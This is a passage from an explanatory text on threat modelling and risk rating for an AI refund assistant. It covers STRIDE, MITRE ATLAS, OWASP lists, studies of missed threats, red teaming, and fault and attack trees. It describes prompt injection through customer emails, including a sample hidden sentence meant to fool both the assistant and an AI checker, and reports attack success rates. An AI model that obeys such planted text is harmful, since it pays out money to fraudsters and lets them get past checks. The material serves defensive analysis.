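| Spoofing | Can someone pass for Maria Santos by writing from an address like hers? | External entities, processes |
| Tampering | Can someone change a refund order on its way to the payment system? | Processes, stores, flows |
| Repudiation | Can a customer who received a refund deny ever asking for it? | External entities, processes |
| Information disclosure | Can a customer get the assistant to reveal somebody else's address? | Processes, stores, flows |
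| Denial of service | Can someone send so many long emails that honest customers get no answer? | Processes, stores, flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a customer make the assistant do something that only a clerk may do? | Processes |

An external entity therefore raises two questions, a process six, and a store or a flow three each. For a diagram with *E* external entities, *P* processes, *S* stores and *F* flows, the number of questions is

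*N* = 2*E* + 6*P* + 3*S* + 3*F*.

The refund assistant has three external entities (6 questions), three processes (18), three stores (9) and ten flows (30), for a total of 63 questions. Each question leads to a list of more specific threats. Microsoft's catalogue lists 16 under information disclosure and 20 under denial of service.

The threats analysts find depend on how the diagram is drawn. Another firm runs the hosted model, so an engineer could reasonably draw it as an external entity. The analysts would then ask two questions about the model instead of the six they would ask about a process, and would skip elevation of privilege, the one that leads to the $200 email. The assistant may order a refund, but a stranger may only ask for one. If the stranger's words can make the assistant order it, he has gained a power he shouldn't have. Analysts who draw the model as a process can find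 this threat without having heard of prompt injection.

Microsoft's guidance also lets analysts treat several elements of the same type as one, to keep the work manageable. This is risky when the elements lie on different sides of a trust boundary. A stranger's email and a clerk's approval are both data flows, but an analyst who examines only the clerk's approval will learn little about the email.

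Analysts also write down their assumptions. If they assume that the mail system rejects forged sender addresses, they can rule out one way of posing as Maria Santos. Somebody then has to check that the mail system does this, and check again when the company changes its mail supplier.

### Who is attacking

According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy in NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on AI by what the attacker wants to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), what they can reach, and how much they know about how the model learned. Here are three attackers the refund company might describe this way.

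| Attacker | Aim | Access | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger with an email address | A refund he isn't owed | Writes to the assistant and reads its answers | Can guess the rules from the answers |
| Someone who controls the tracking site | Refunds for accomplices | Changes text that the assistant reads, but doesn't see its answers | Knows that shops use the site to check deliveries |
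| A contributor to a software library | Secret keys from any company that installs the library | Changes code inside the service | Needs to know nothing about refunds |

These descriptions help the company judge its defences. Keeping the refund limit secret does little against a stranger who can send forty emails and compare the answers. A filter on customers' emails does nothing against the other two attackers.

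### What a language model adds

Systems that use language models face the threats of ordinary software and some of their own, as Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences. In one of their examples, a problem with open-source software that ChatGPT relied on exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. An analyst who considered only the model would have missed this ordinary software threat.

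The most important addition is a model's failure to reliably separate instructions from data, the weakness behind the $200 email. Database programmers once had a similar problem when customers typed commands into boxes meant for names. They can prevent it by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Engineers have no equally dependable way to do this with a language model.

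Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, is also generally considered unpatchable, so the industry blocks particular attacks, makes others harder and layers several defences. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI. They would record prompt injection as a class of weakness and each working attack as a separate instance, so that nobody mistakes blocking one attack for fixing the weakness.

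Poisoning is hard to see on the diagram because it can happen before anything on the diagram exists. The refund assistant's data flows begin with a customer's email, so the text the provider used for training doesn't appear. The company can add that text as another outside source, but can do little about it except question the provider. If the company trains a model further on its own old emails, anyone who can email that mailbox can add text to the training data.

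A model can also leak what it learned. Moia and colleagues note that models memorise some of their training text, which can include personal information, secret keys and a company's private data. An attacker may try to reconstruct this text through repeated questions, or to find out whether it included a particular person's record. If the refund company trained its model on old emails, Maria Santos's address might be in the model's weights as well as in the account records, and a password on those records would not protect the copy in the model. STRIDE includes a question about whether a process can disclose information, but the analysts have to realise that the model is a kind of data store as well as a process.

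### Catalogues of known attacks

Few companies employ someone who knows all of this, so engineers use published catalogues as checklists. They take each entry, ask which part of their diagram it could affect, and write down what would stop it.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. Its "tactics" are the attacker's goals at each stage, and its "techniques" are ways of reaching them. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. For example, "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The refund company could use the grades to decide which techniques to deal with first, though attackers can also learn techniques from published research.

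ATLAS can also help a company choose where to put its defences. When MITRE (2026) investigated the AI agent OpenClaw, it mapped attacks to ATLAS and looked for choke points, meaning techniques that attackers depend on. Many attacks on the refund assistant would have to get it to order a payment, so a check at that step is more useful than a filter for one kind of email. MITRE has also been turning ATLAS entries into software that imitates attacks. According to MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026), the early scenarios included prompt injection against organisations' chatbots.

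The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a much shorter list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP Updates Top 10 Security Risks for LLM Applications*, the first five risks, in order, are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency (giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs), supply-chain weaknesses, and data or model poisoning. The other five are unbounded consumption (letting people run up unlimited work or cost), misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and poor handling of a model's output. Because the refund assistant takes actions, its engineers should also go through OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

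OWASP's ranking combines expert opinion with data on thousands of incidents, and the two sometimes differ. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection wouldn't make the top ten if OWASP ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so few clear cases reach a public database. That is plausible, and companies also have reasons to keep quiet about breaches. But the low count is also consistent with experts overrating the danger, and we can't tell from the incident data which explanation is right.

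For prompt injection, OWASP advises designers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and where its output may go. This advice applies regardless of the ranking.

Some risks on the OWASP list can cause harm without an attacker. Misinformation is one, and OWASP counts it among the leading risks by number of incidents. Excessive agency is another, because a model can do damage when it misinterprets an honest request. Including such risks helps a company that wants a single list, but a team that has gone through all ten entries may wrongly conclude that it has also done a hazard analysis.

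Catalogues also go out of date. ATLAS had 66 techniques in September 2025 and, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, 84 by November, with more added in February 2026. A team that worked through the whole catalogue in September would have had many new techniques to check by the end of the year. In favour of catalogues, Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) argues that teams without a shared vocabulary tend to overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". I suspect teams with a shared vocabulary can treat those risks just as mechanically.

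A checklist won't reveal weaknesses specific to how one company works. No general catalogue lists the delay that let the refund company pay twice for the same broken lamp, yet a customer who notices it can exploit it every week, reporting each breakage both by phone and by email. The STPA revealed the gap because it covered what the assistant knows when it pays. An analyst who had seen that result would only need to ask who might profit from it.

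### How many threats analysts miss

Before anyone applied STRIDE to language models, Scandariato and colleagues measured how well people used it on ordinary software. They had 57 master's students in computer science analyse a system for publishing newspapers online. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a version with almost no security mechanisms. In the third year, 16 students in four teams analysed a version with login and permission controls.

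Two security experts decided which entries in Microsoft's catalogue applied, and then marked the first ten teams' reports. On average, a team found 21.1 real threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 that weren't real. About 81% of the threats a team reported were real, but it found only 36% of the real threats. In the third year, those figures were 76% and 31%.

Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The best team had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, and reported the most false threats, 15. Spending more hours didn't reliably improve a team's results. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more. Scandariato and colleagues had the impression that students didn't realise how much they had missed.

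The participants were beginners, though they were well motivated and had about 50 pages of documentation. Experienced analysts might do much better. However, the experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in Microsoft's catalogue, so the figures leave out any missed attack that the catalogue lacked.

### Three AI methods on a system that reads email

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested methods designed for AI on a real company's product. The product, which is very similar to the refund assistant, reads customers' emails and PDF attachments, checks them, and writes market reports tailored to each customer. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. Ordinary STRIDE would produce 166 questions about it.

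To choose the methods, the researchers searched the literature in June 2025, screened 337 papers and narrowed them down to eight. They picked three:

- The AI-as-a-Service framework groups what needs protection into data, model, environment and process, and gives a STRIDE-based list of threats for each group.
- ADMIn starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- ThreatFinderAI is a software tool with its own symbols for things like prompts and ready-trained models. It suggests threats from outside catalogues, including ATLAS.

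The researchers applied the methods only to four processes that use AI (elsewhere they count three) and to the data flowing in and out of them. They then checked the results against the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. One of its ten categories, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some systems use to search documents, didn't apply to this product.

| OWASP category, 2025 edition | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
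| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
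| Found, out of nine | 3 | 4 | 4 |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI found the same four categories, and the AI-as-a-Service framework found three of those four. A company that used all three would still have missed the other five categories. In contrast, the two English hospital teams' FMEA lists filled many of each other's gaps.

Two of the gaps, supply chain weaknesses and excessive agency, would matter a lot to the refund company. The first includes the tampered software library, and the second includes an assistant that can edit accounts when it only needs to read them. OWASP ranks excessive agency third and supply chain weaknesses fourth in its 2026 edition.

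The methods are part of the cause, because none of them has symbols or threat lists to prompt analysts about third-party libraries and similar components. The study's scope may also have contributed. The researchers looked only at the AI processes and their immediate data flows, but an agent's excessive power lies in what surrounds the model.

They were also strict about matching threats to categories, leaving a category empty where the match was unclear. For example, the AI-as-a-Service framework got no credit for prompt injection, even though it covers "evasion" attacks, in which someone manipulates input to change a model's behaviour. With looser matching, it might have scored four out of nine. I don't see a similar argument for giving credit on the supply chain.

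The "four out of nine" result and the students' 36% don't show that AI methods do slightly better, because the two studies counted different things. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues counted whole categories, and a method could get credit for a category with a single relevant threat, while Scandariato and colleagues counted individual threats. The 2026 study also covers only one system and one group of analysts, as its authors acknowledge, so it is better evidence of which kinds of threat are missed than of how many.

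Seven members of the company's development team then rated each method on seven criteria, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve how people work with the system. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team wouldn't have noticed on its own that data could leak through cloud services. The developers said that to adopt a method, they would want templates, a short training session and a connection to their task-tracking software.

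None of the seven developers had used the methods. They had read a report on the results, so their scores for effort are guesses about how much work the methods would take. The report also listed which OWASP categories each method had covered. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues find that the low scores for human problems are consistent with this coverage table, but this is weak confirmation because the developers had seen the table before they answered.

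### Newer versions of STRIDE

Several people have extended STRIDE to cover AI in response to these gaps, but their tests have generally not measured whether analysts find more real threats.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents and automates the whole analysis. Several models that can read images list the threats they find in a system diagram, and another model merges their lists. The researchers trained the image-reading models on machine-generated diagrams with threats already marked, setting aside a sixth of the roughly 1,200 diagrams for testing.

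That left about 200 diagrams on which they could have counted correct, false and missed threats, as Scandariato and colleagues did. Instead, they published training curves and example outputs. In one example, a model identified only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also identified poisoned context and unsafe tool use. The model had clearly learned to name more kinds of threat, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate. In the training curves, the models' error on diagrams outside the training set was up to three times their error on the training set, which Bandara and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting, or learning the examples too closely. They describe ASTRIDE as accurate and say it reduces dependence on human experts, but they report no accuracy figures and no comparison with an expert.

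Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep the six categories and give them new meanings. Tampering becomes the poisoning of data or models, and elevation of privilege becomes getting past a model's safety training. They tried the method on a chatbot in a test environment that, like the refund assistant, took in customers' emails. The analysis picked out those emails as a way in. The researchers then ran 50 hostile prompts three times each, and 80% of the attacks succeeded. After they had stripped formatting from the text the chatbot retrieved and put markers around the emails, 15% succeeded. (With 30 runs in each category of attack, some of the published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of attacks, so they are presumably rounded.)

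This is good evidence that the two defences helped on that chatbot, which used a small model, Llama-3-8b, but much weaker evidence that the threat modelling was useful. Anyone who had read the first entry on the OWASP list would have suspected the emails, and no second team analysed the chatbot without STRIDE-AI to see what they would miss.

A 15% success rate is also less comforting than it looks. Suppose an attacker sends ten different emails, each with an independent 15% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

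1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80,

which brings the attacker back to 80%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a defence that stops one email may stop similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from failures. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz accept that their defences leave some risk, and that no current measure removes prompt injection entirely.

A team that used only the new AI meanings could miss threats that the old checklist covers. In STRIDE-AI, spoofing means impersonating a model, for instance with a fake service that records what people type into it. The refund company has more reason to worry about somebody impersonating Maria Santos, which is spoofing in the old sense, so it seems better to check for both.

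### Harms without an attacker, and the dispute over red teams

Khlaaf thinks AI researchers use these methods too readily. Threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, so Khlaaf argues that it is poorly suited to finding harm the system causes by itself. For example, an analyst could answer all 63 questions about the refund assistant correctly and never discover that it confuses two honest customers called Maria Santos, because every question is about what somebody might do to the system.

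Khlaaf's argument also explains some of the gaps that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found. Misinformation and excessive agency can cause harm when nobody is attacking, so it isn't surprising that methods for finding attacks overlooked them. The argument doesn't explain the supply-chain gap, because a tampered library is an attack from outside the system, which threat modelling is meant to find.

Khlaaf makes a related complaint about "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean trying to get harmful output from a model so that its developers can correct it later. Khlaaf regards this as a test of safety, not security, and would call it boundary testing or stress testing.

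At the refund company, an AI red team in the sense that Khlaaf criticises would type provocative messages and note whether the assistant replied with insults or dangerous advice. A security red team would try to steal money and watch whether anyone noticed. If the manager learned of the theft only from the weekly totals, that would be as important a result as the theft itself.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes work by Microsoft's red team that fits Khlaaf's account fairly well. The team looks for kinds of harm that existing safety tests don't measure, such as what someone with bad intentions could do with an unusually persuasive model. Like the chatbot's scam letter, this is a safety matter because of the direction of the harm, but also a security matter because someone intends it. Somebody should look for such harms either way, and a fixed set of test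 questions can't reveal a harm its writers hadn't thought of.

Sinha and colleagues argue for borrowing more from cybersecurity, based on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. None of the cybersecurity papers mentioned exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or breaking into its ordinary software. A thief will use whichever weakness is available, so even if the refund assistant resists every hostile email, the thief can still get in if a clerk's password is easy to guess.

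Sinha and colleagues argue that weaknesses often come from how a system's parts fit together. Parts that are secure separately can be insecure when combined, and good controls can make a system secure even if its parts aren't. This is their answer to the objection that AI differs so much from other software that it needs its own procedures for reporting weaknesses and rewarding those who find them, and that the habits of cybersecurity would hold the field back. I find their argument convincing for a product like the refund assistant, where most of the protection has to come from outside the model. However, they don't report a trial in which a mixed team found more weaknesses than two separate teams.

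Their case doesn't really conflict with Khlaaf's either. Sinha and colleagues are mostly concerned with attackers, and when they discuss harms such as damage to users' mental health, they tell red teams to consult psychologists and other specialists. Qi and colleagues observe that safety researchers increasingly consider attackers too, because an attack can cause the behaviour that safety measures are meant to prevent. The refund company can use cybersecurity methods for the man with the $200 email and still need something else for the two Marias.

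Another criticism is that companies choose what their red teams test. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) discusses the charge that red teams can start from whatever threat model suits their idea of safety, which can reduce the exercise to "security theater" for times when people worry about AI. The results also depend heavily on who does the testing. If the refund company tells its red team only to send rude messages, the assistant may pass without anyone having tried to steal money. Outsiders can judge how much a pass means only if the company publishes which attackers the team imitated and which it left out.

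## Rating risks: accidents and deliberate attacks

To decide which of its listed hazards and threats to deal with first, the refund company has to rate how bad each event would be and how likely it is. Severity is easier to compare, because a customer loses the same $40 whether the cause is a machine's mistake or a planned theft. Likelihood is much harder to compare because a failure rate can describe accidents fairly well but is less useful for attacks, where an attacker looks for the weakest point, repeats whatever works and can tell other people about it.

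### A fault tree for the wrong payment

Engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s to show how failures combine to cause an unwanted event. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) names the US Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the bodies that require them.

A fault tree has the unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. An AND gate joins causes that must all happen, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. Analysts break the causes down until they reach basic events whose probabilities they can estimate, then combine those probabilities up the tree. If two events are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*, an AND gate gives *p* × *q*. An OR gate gives 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is close to *p* + *q* when both are small.

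This lets analysts estimate the probability of an accident that is too rare to measure by counting past cases. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale example was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study of American nuclear power.

For the refund assistant, the top event is a payment to the wrong person. Suppose that the assistant picks the wrong account in 1% of cases, and that a separate check misses 2% of those errors. The top event needs both failures, so its probability is

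0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002,

or once in 5,000 cases. At 1,000 refund requests a day, the company would pay the wrong person about once every five days.

A clerk who mistypes an account number can also cause the top event, even if the assistant makes no mistake. If that happens once in 10,000 cases, the total probability of the top event rises to about 0.0003. The tree then has two minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of basic events sufficient to cause the top event. One contains the wrong account and the missed check, and the other contains only the clerk's typing error.

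For accidents, a cut set matters in proportion to its probability, so typing errors account for a third of the wrong payments. An attacker can choose among the same cut sets. If he can persuade a clerk to type the number he wants, it doesn't matter that clerks rarely mistype numbers.

### The same tree with an attacker

Suppose a man opens an account in the name of Maria Santos and finds a wording that always makes the assistant pick his account. The first failure now has a probability of 1 instead of 0.01. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.02, the chance that the check misses it. This is a hundred times the accident rate, even though the assistant and the check are the same as before.

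He can also try again. If his attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in a hundred succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

In a hundred ordinary requests, the same two failures have about a 2% chance of causing at least one wrong payment. If the attacker posts his wording on a forum and 500 people each try it once, the company should expect ten wrong payments.

If the company blocks an account after three failed attempts, one attacker's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%, at least until he opens more accounts. The block would barely reduce accidents, because honest customers rarely fail the check three times.

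Everything so far depends on the check failing independently of the assistant. The general rule for two failures *A* and *B* is

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*),

and analysts may replace the last term with P(*B*) only if *A* makes no difference to *B*. Suppose the check is a second language model that reads the same email. One hidden sentence, such as "the order number has already been verified", might deceive both models. The probability that the check fails, given that the assistant has failed, could then be close to 1, and nearly every attempt would succeed.

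The two failures may not be independent in accidents either. If a confusing email misleads the assistant, it may well mislead a second model used as the check. If the check missed half of these errors instead of 2%, the company would pay the wrong person once in 200 cases, 25 times the rate calculated in the tree. A check that compares order numbers in ordinary code, without reading the email, is much less likely to make the same mistake as the assistant.

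Analysts can represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues point out that this suits attacks with several stages, where a later stage can succeed only if an earlier one has. But somebody has to supply all the conditional probabilities, and experts find it difficult to give reliable ones.

Some attacks do have usable rates. If the company receives 3,000 fraudulent emails a year, 2% of them work and each success costs $200, it loses $12,000 a year. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method for putting figures on cyber risk, uses roughly this calculation. Analysts estimate how often attackers try, how vulnerable the system is and how much each successful attack costs. They enter a range for each estimate, and a computer draws many combinations from the ranges to show how the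 total loss could vary.

This seems reasonable for petty fraud, where many people try similar things every year. It works less well once somebody discovers a new method. Jackson and colleagues object that methods like FAIR assume attackers are human and have fairly stable characteristics, whereas improvements in AI can quickly make a weakness easier to exploit. If that happens, last year's 2% would be a poor estimate for this year.

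### Attack trees and the cheapest route

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into steps. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the idea to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss published in 1991, which closely resembled fault trees. The name "attack tree" appeared in a 1998 paper by Salter and colleagues, though people often credit it to Bruce Schneier alone. By 2012 there were more than 30 related methods.

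Analysts can estimate the cost of an attack without knowing how often anyone will attempt it. They start with the cost of each of the lowest steps in the attack tree and work upwards, taking the lowest cost where the attacker can choose between steps and the sum where he needs all of them. They can estimate the time and skill required in a similar way.

| | The attacker can choose between steps | The attacker needs all the steps |
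| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Take the lowest | Add them up |
| Time | Take the shortest | Add them up if the steps come one after another, or take the longest if they run together |
| Skill | Take the lowest | Take the highest |

Suppose the goal is a refund that the attacker isn't owed. He can bribe a clerk for $5,000. Or he can write a deceptive email, which costs him $50 in time and tools, and get it past the check, which costs another $200. The cheapest attack costs

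min(5,000, 50 + 200) = $250.

The company should therefore start with the email. If it improves the check so that getting past it costs $2,000, the cheapest attack will cost $2,050. Once getting past the check costs more than $4,950, bribery is cheaper, and improving the check further doesn't raise the cost of the cheapest attack. The company should then work on its supervision of clerks.

The minimum is a good guide only if both routes are worth the same to the attacker. A bribed clerk might approve a $20,000 payment, while the assistant can't refund more than $50. Moia and colleagues note that some attacks cost more than they bring in, and that stolen data can lose its value before an attacker has finished.

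A $250 attack on a $50 refund can be profitable if it is repeated, because most of the $250 goes on finding a wording that works, and the attacker pays for that only once. After six refunds of $49 he has received $294, and a friend who copies the email starts with almost no costs. For every step in the tree, the company needs to know whether an attacker pays for it each time or only the first time.

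Probabilities are harder to work out this way than costs. Kordy and colleagues explain that analysts need either an extra assumption, such as that all the lowest steps are independent, or a different method. An email that defeats both the assistant and the check violates the independence assumption here, as it does in the fault tree.

The arithmetic also can't reveal a missing branch. If a clerk's stolen password costs $100 but nobody thought to include it, the company will put the cheapest attack at $250 and work on the wrong problem. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (Nishihara, Souma and colleagues, 2022) shows how analysts can test part of a tree by writing down what each step achieves and checking whether the results together achieve the goal above. Its case study is a car's network, where an attacker wants login details for the entertainment system and could take the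 unit apart, guess the details or eavesdrop.

In the refund tree, the email gets the assistant to propose a payment, and passing the check gets the payment system to accept it. If a clerk must also approve every refund, these two steps aren't enough to produce a payment, so the tree is missing a step and the $250 figure is too low. The test is good at exposing missing steps within a route, but an analyst who has never thought of stolen passwords will probably still leave out that route.

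### What the rating scales measure

Companies seldom have a probability or a cost for every risk they list, so they use scales with a few grades. The widely used scales combine a measure of harm with a measure of likelihood or ease, but the measures differ from scale to scale.

| Scale | How bad it would be | How likely or easy it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MIL-STD-882E, for US military systems | Severity, in four categories | Probability, from frequent to improbable |
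| ISO 26262, for accidents caused by faults in cars | Severity of injuries | Exposure and controllability |
| ISO/SAE 21434, for attacks on cars | Impact on safety, money, operation and privacy | Attack feasibility |
| CVSS 3.1, for software vulnerabilities | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability | How an attacker gets in, and what the attack requires |
| DREAD, for threats to software | Damage and affected users | Reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability |

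Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers give each hazard a number for severity and a letter for probability. A rating of 1E means catastrophic but improbable, and 4A means negligible but frequent. Unlike FMEA's risk priority number, which combines these judgements into a single score, the rating shows them separately, so readers can distinguish a rare catastrophe from a frequent minor hazard.

The military definitions of severity fit a refund desk badly. They put any loss under $100,000 in the lowest category if nobody is seriously injured, so the company would have to misdirect 2,500 refunds of $40 to reach the next one. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) adapted the standard for Codex, an early model that wrote computer code. Khlaaf later applied the severity categories from that paper to general-purpose models.

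| Category | Part of the adapted definition | An example from the refund assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | A reply gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, who kills her |
| 2. Critical | Consequential errors for many people | The assistant rejects valid claims from thousands of people who write imperfect English |
| 3. Major | Consequential errors for a few people | Three customers miss their rent because large refunds went elsewhere |
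| 4. Minor | Errors without long-term harm | The wrong Maria Santos gets $40 and a clerk reverses the payment |

The OpenAI team also considered how harm would be distributed, because the harm from a hazard that looks moderate on average can affect almost only one group. This would matter for the customers who write imperfect English.

A probability grade depends heavily on whether it describes one request, one day or the whole life of the assistant, so an analyst has to say which. In one of Khlaaf's examples, "occasional" means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten, or that the event "will occur several times". A wrong payment in one request out of 5,000 is too rare for the numerical range. But a company that handles 365,000 requests a year will make 73 such payments, which fits the verbal definition.

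MIL-STD-882E also makes an exception for software, because engineers can't estimate its failure probability from past data as they can for hardware. Instead, they rate how much control the software has, from autonomous to none, and combine this with severity to decide how thoroughly to test it. An assistant that pays refunds on its own would need more testing than one that drafts them for a clerk to approve, even if both use the same model. This approach seems sensible for AI agents, because the company knows what it has allowed the assistant to do even when it doesn't know how often the assistant will go wrong.

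MIL-STD-882E does little to define specific measures for each level of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025). The paper describes how military projects can use the automotive standard ISO 26262 alongside MIL-STD-882E.

### Two standards for the same car

Car makers rate accidents and attacks under separate standards. For accidents caused by faults in a car's electronics, ISO 26262 requires them to rate severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, such as driving fast on a wet road. Controllability is how easily the driver or someone else could still prevent the harm. The three ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or a level from A to D applies, where D requires the most rigorous development.

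The three ratings describe how bad a fault would be if it happened, not how likely it is. Engineers use them to decide how rigorously they must develop the system to make the fault unlikely. For the refund desk, controllability would be the clerk's chance of reversing a payment before anyone has spent the money.

Exposure stops being useful for rating a risk when somebody can deliberately create the dangerous situation. In the case of the broken lamp that the company refunded twice, exposure is low because few honest customers phone and email about the same lamp on the same day. But a thief who knows about the delay in the records can do so whenever he likes.

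ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in cars, therefore has no exposure rating. Analysts rate the impact of an attack from negligible to severe, and its feasibility from very low to high. They can rate feasibility by estimating how much time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attack needs, and how long the attacker has the necessary access. According to Nishihara and colleagues, EVITA, a European car security project, estimated such "attack potentials" using attack trees.

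The lamp fraud needs a telephone, an email address and one piece of inside knowledge, so its feasibility is high. The feasibility rating doesn't show how many people will attempt it, because that also depends on the reward. A determined criminal gang may attempt a difficult attack to get every customer's bank details, while a $40 refund may attract nobody, even if the attack is easy.

Feasibility also changes over time. Moia and colleagues mention the argument that attackers' skill matters less now that ready-made attacks and language models are easy to get. An attack that needed an expert when the company rated it may need little skill a year later, so the company should record its reasons for each rating and revisit them.

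### CVSS, DREAD and the charge of subjectivity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a software weakness a score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, analysts make eight choices to get the base score. Four describe the attack: where it can come from, how complex it is, what access the attacker already needs, and whether a user has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The last three rate the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high.

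FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, says the score measures severity, not risk. A high score means an attack would be serious and fairly easy, not that anyone is likely to try it.

Khlaaf cites critics who say that security scores lack academic rigour and are subjective. Two analysts could give the $200 email very different scores, for example. Suppose they agree that the stranger can send it from anywhere without special access or help from a user, that it affects only integrity, and that the damage doesn't spread. One analyst rates the attack as complex, because the model doesn't always obey, and the loss of integrity as low, because the stranger gets only one refund. The CVSS formula then gives 3.7, which counts as low severity. The other rates the attack as simple, because anybody can keep sending emails, and the loss of integrity as high, because a stranger is controlling payments.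 With those ratings, the formula gives 7.5, which counts as high severity.

Moia and colleagues scored dozens of threats to systems that use language models, and acknowledge that the scores reflect their own interpretations. They used CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's Risk Rating, which has finer grades and includes the attacker's motive and skill. Six threats fell in the "critical" category under OWASP's method, but none did under CVSS.

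OWASP's labels also produced some odd results. One attack on availability averaged 5.8 out of 9 for both likelihood and impact, and received a "medium" label. One threat to confidentiality averaged 6.5 for likelihood and 3.8 for impact, and received a "high" label because OWASP's top band begins at 6. Multiplying the averages gives about 33 for the first and 24 for the second, which would reverse the order. A company that looked only at the labels might deal with the lesser problem first because the attack on availability scored 0.2 points below the top band.

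Scores sometimes differ because the setting differs, which is not evidence of subjectivity. Moia and colleagues gave an attacker who impersonates a user a CVSS score of 6.4 when the model runs in the cloud, but 5.0 when it runs on the user's own device. They explain that anyone can try to reach a cloud service remotely, whereas the attack on the device requires physical access. The refund company therefore shouldn't copy a score from somebody else's analysis without checking where that system runs.

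CVSS scores can also miss how risk differs between settings. Moia and colleagues consider insiders a greater threat when another company runs the machines, because the model's developer doesn't know who has access to them. They found no way to express this difference in the score.

DREAD stands for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Analysts typically score each factor and average the five scores. The discoverability score is especially likely to become outdated. If the company scores the $200 email low on discoverability because few people know the wording, one forum post can make that score wrong overnight.

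Some people have proposed that programmes which reward the public for finding harms in AI should rank those harms with scores like DREAD. Khlaaf objects that such scores rate individual vulnerabilities and don't model threats to the design as a whole. The scores also fit accidents badly. An analyst could rate the damage from the mix-up between the two Marias and count the affected customers, but rating its "exploitability" makes little sense because nobody is exploiting the mistake.

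The charge of subjectivity also applies to safety scales. Khlaaf's own severity categories distinguish "moderate" from "negligible" losses without giving an amount, and the British radiotherapy staff's FMEA scores varied widely. So a low score under any of these methods is a weak reason to ignore a threat. The company can reduce the problem by having two people score each entry separately and then discuss any large differences, which often come from different assumptions about how the attack works.

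### Why likelihood is hard even without an attacker

The company may not be able to measure accidents reliably either. Jackson and colleagues explain that the nuclear industry's methods don't transfer easily because they rely on engineers identifying in advance most of the ways a system could fail. A language model accepts almost any text, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and its wrong answers can look just like right ones. If the assistant confidently names the wrong account, there may be no record of the failure.

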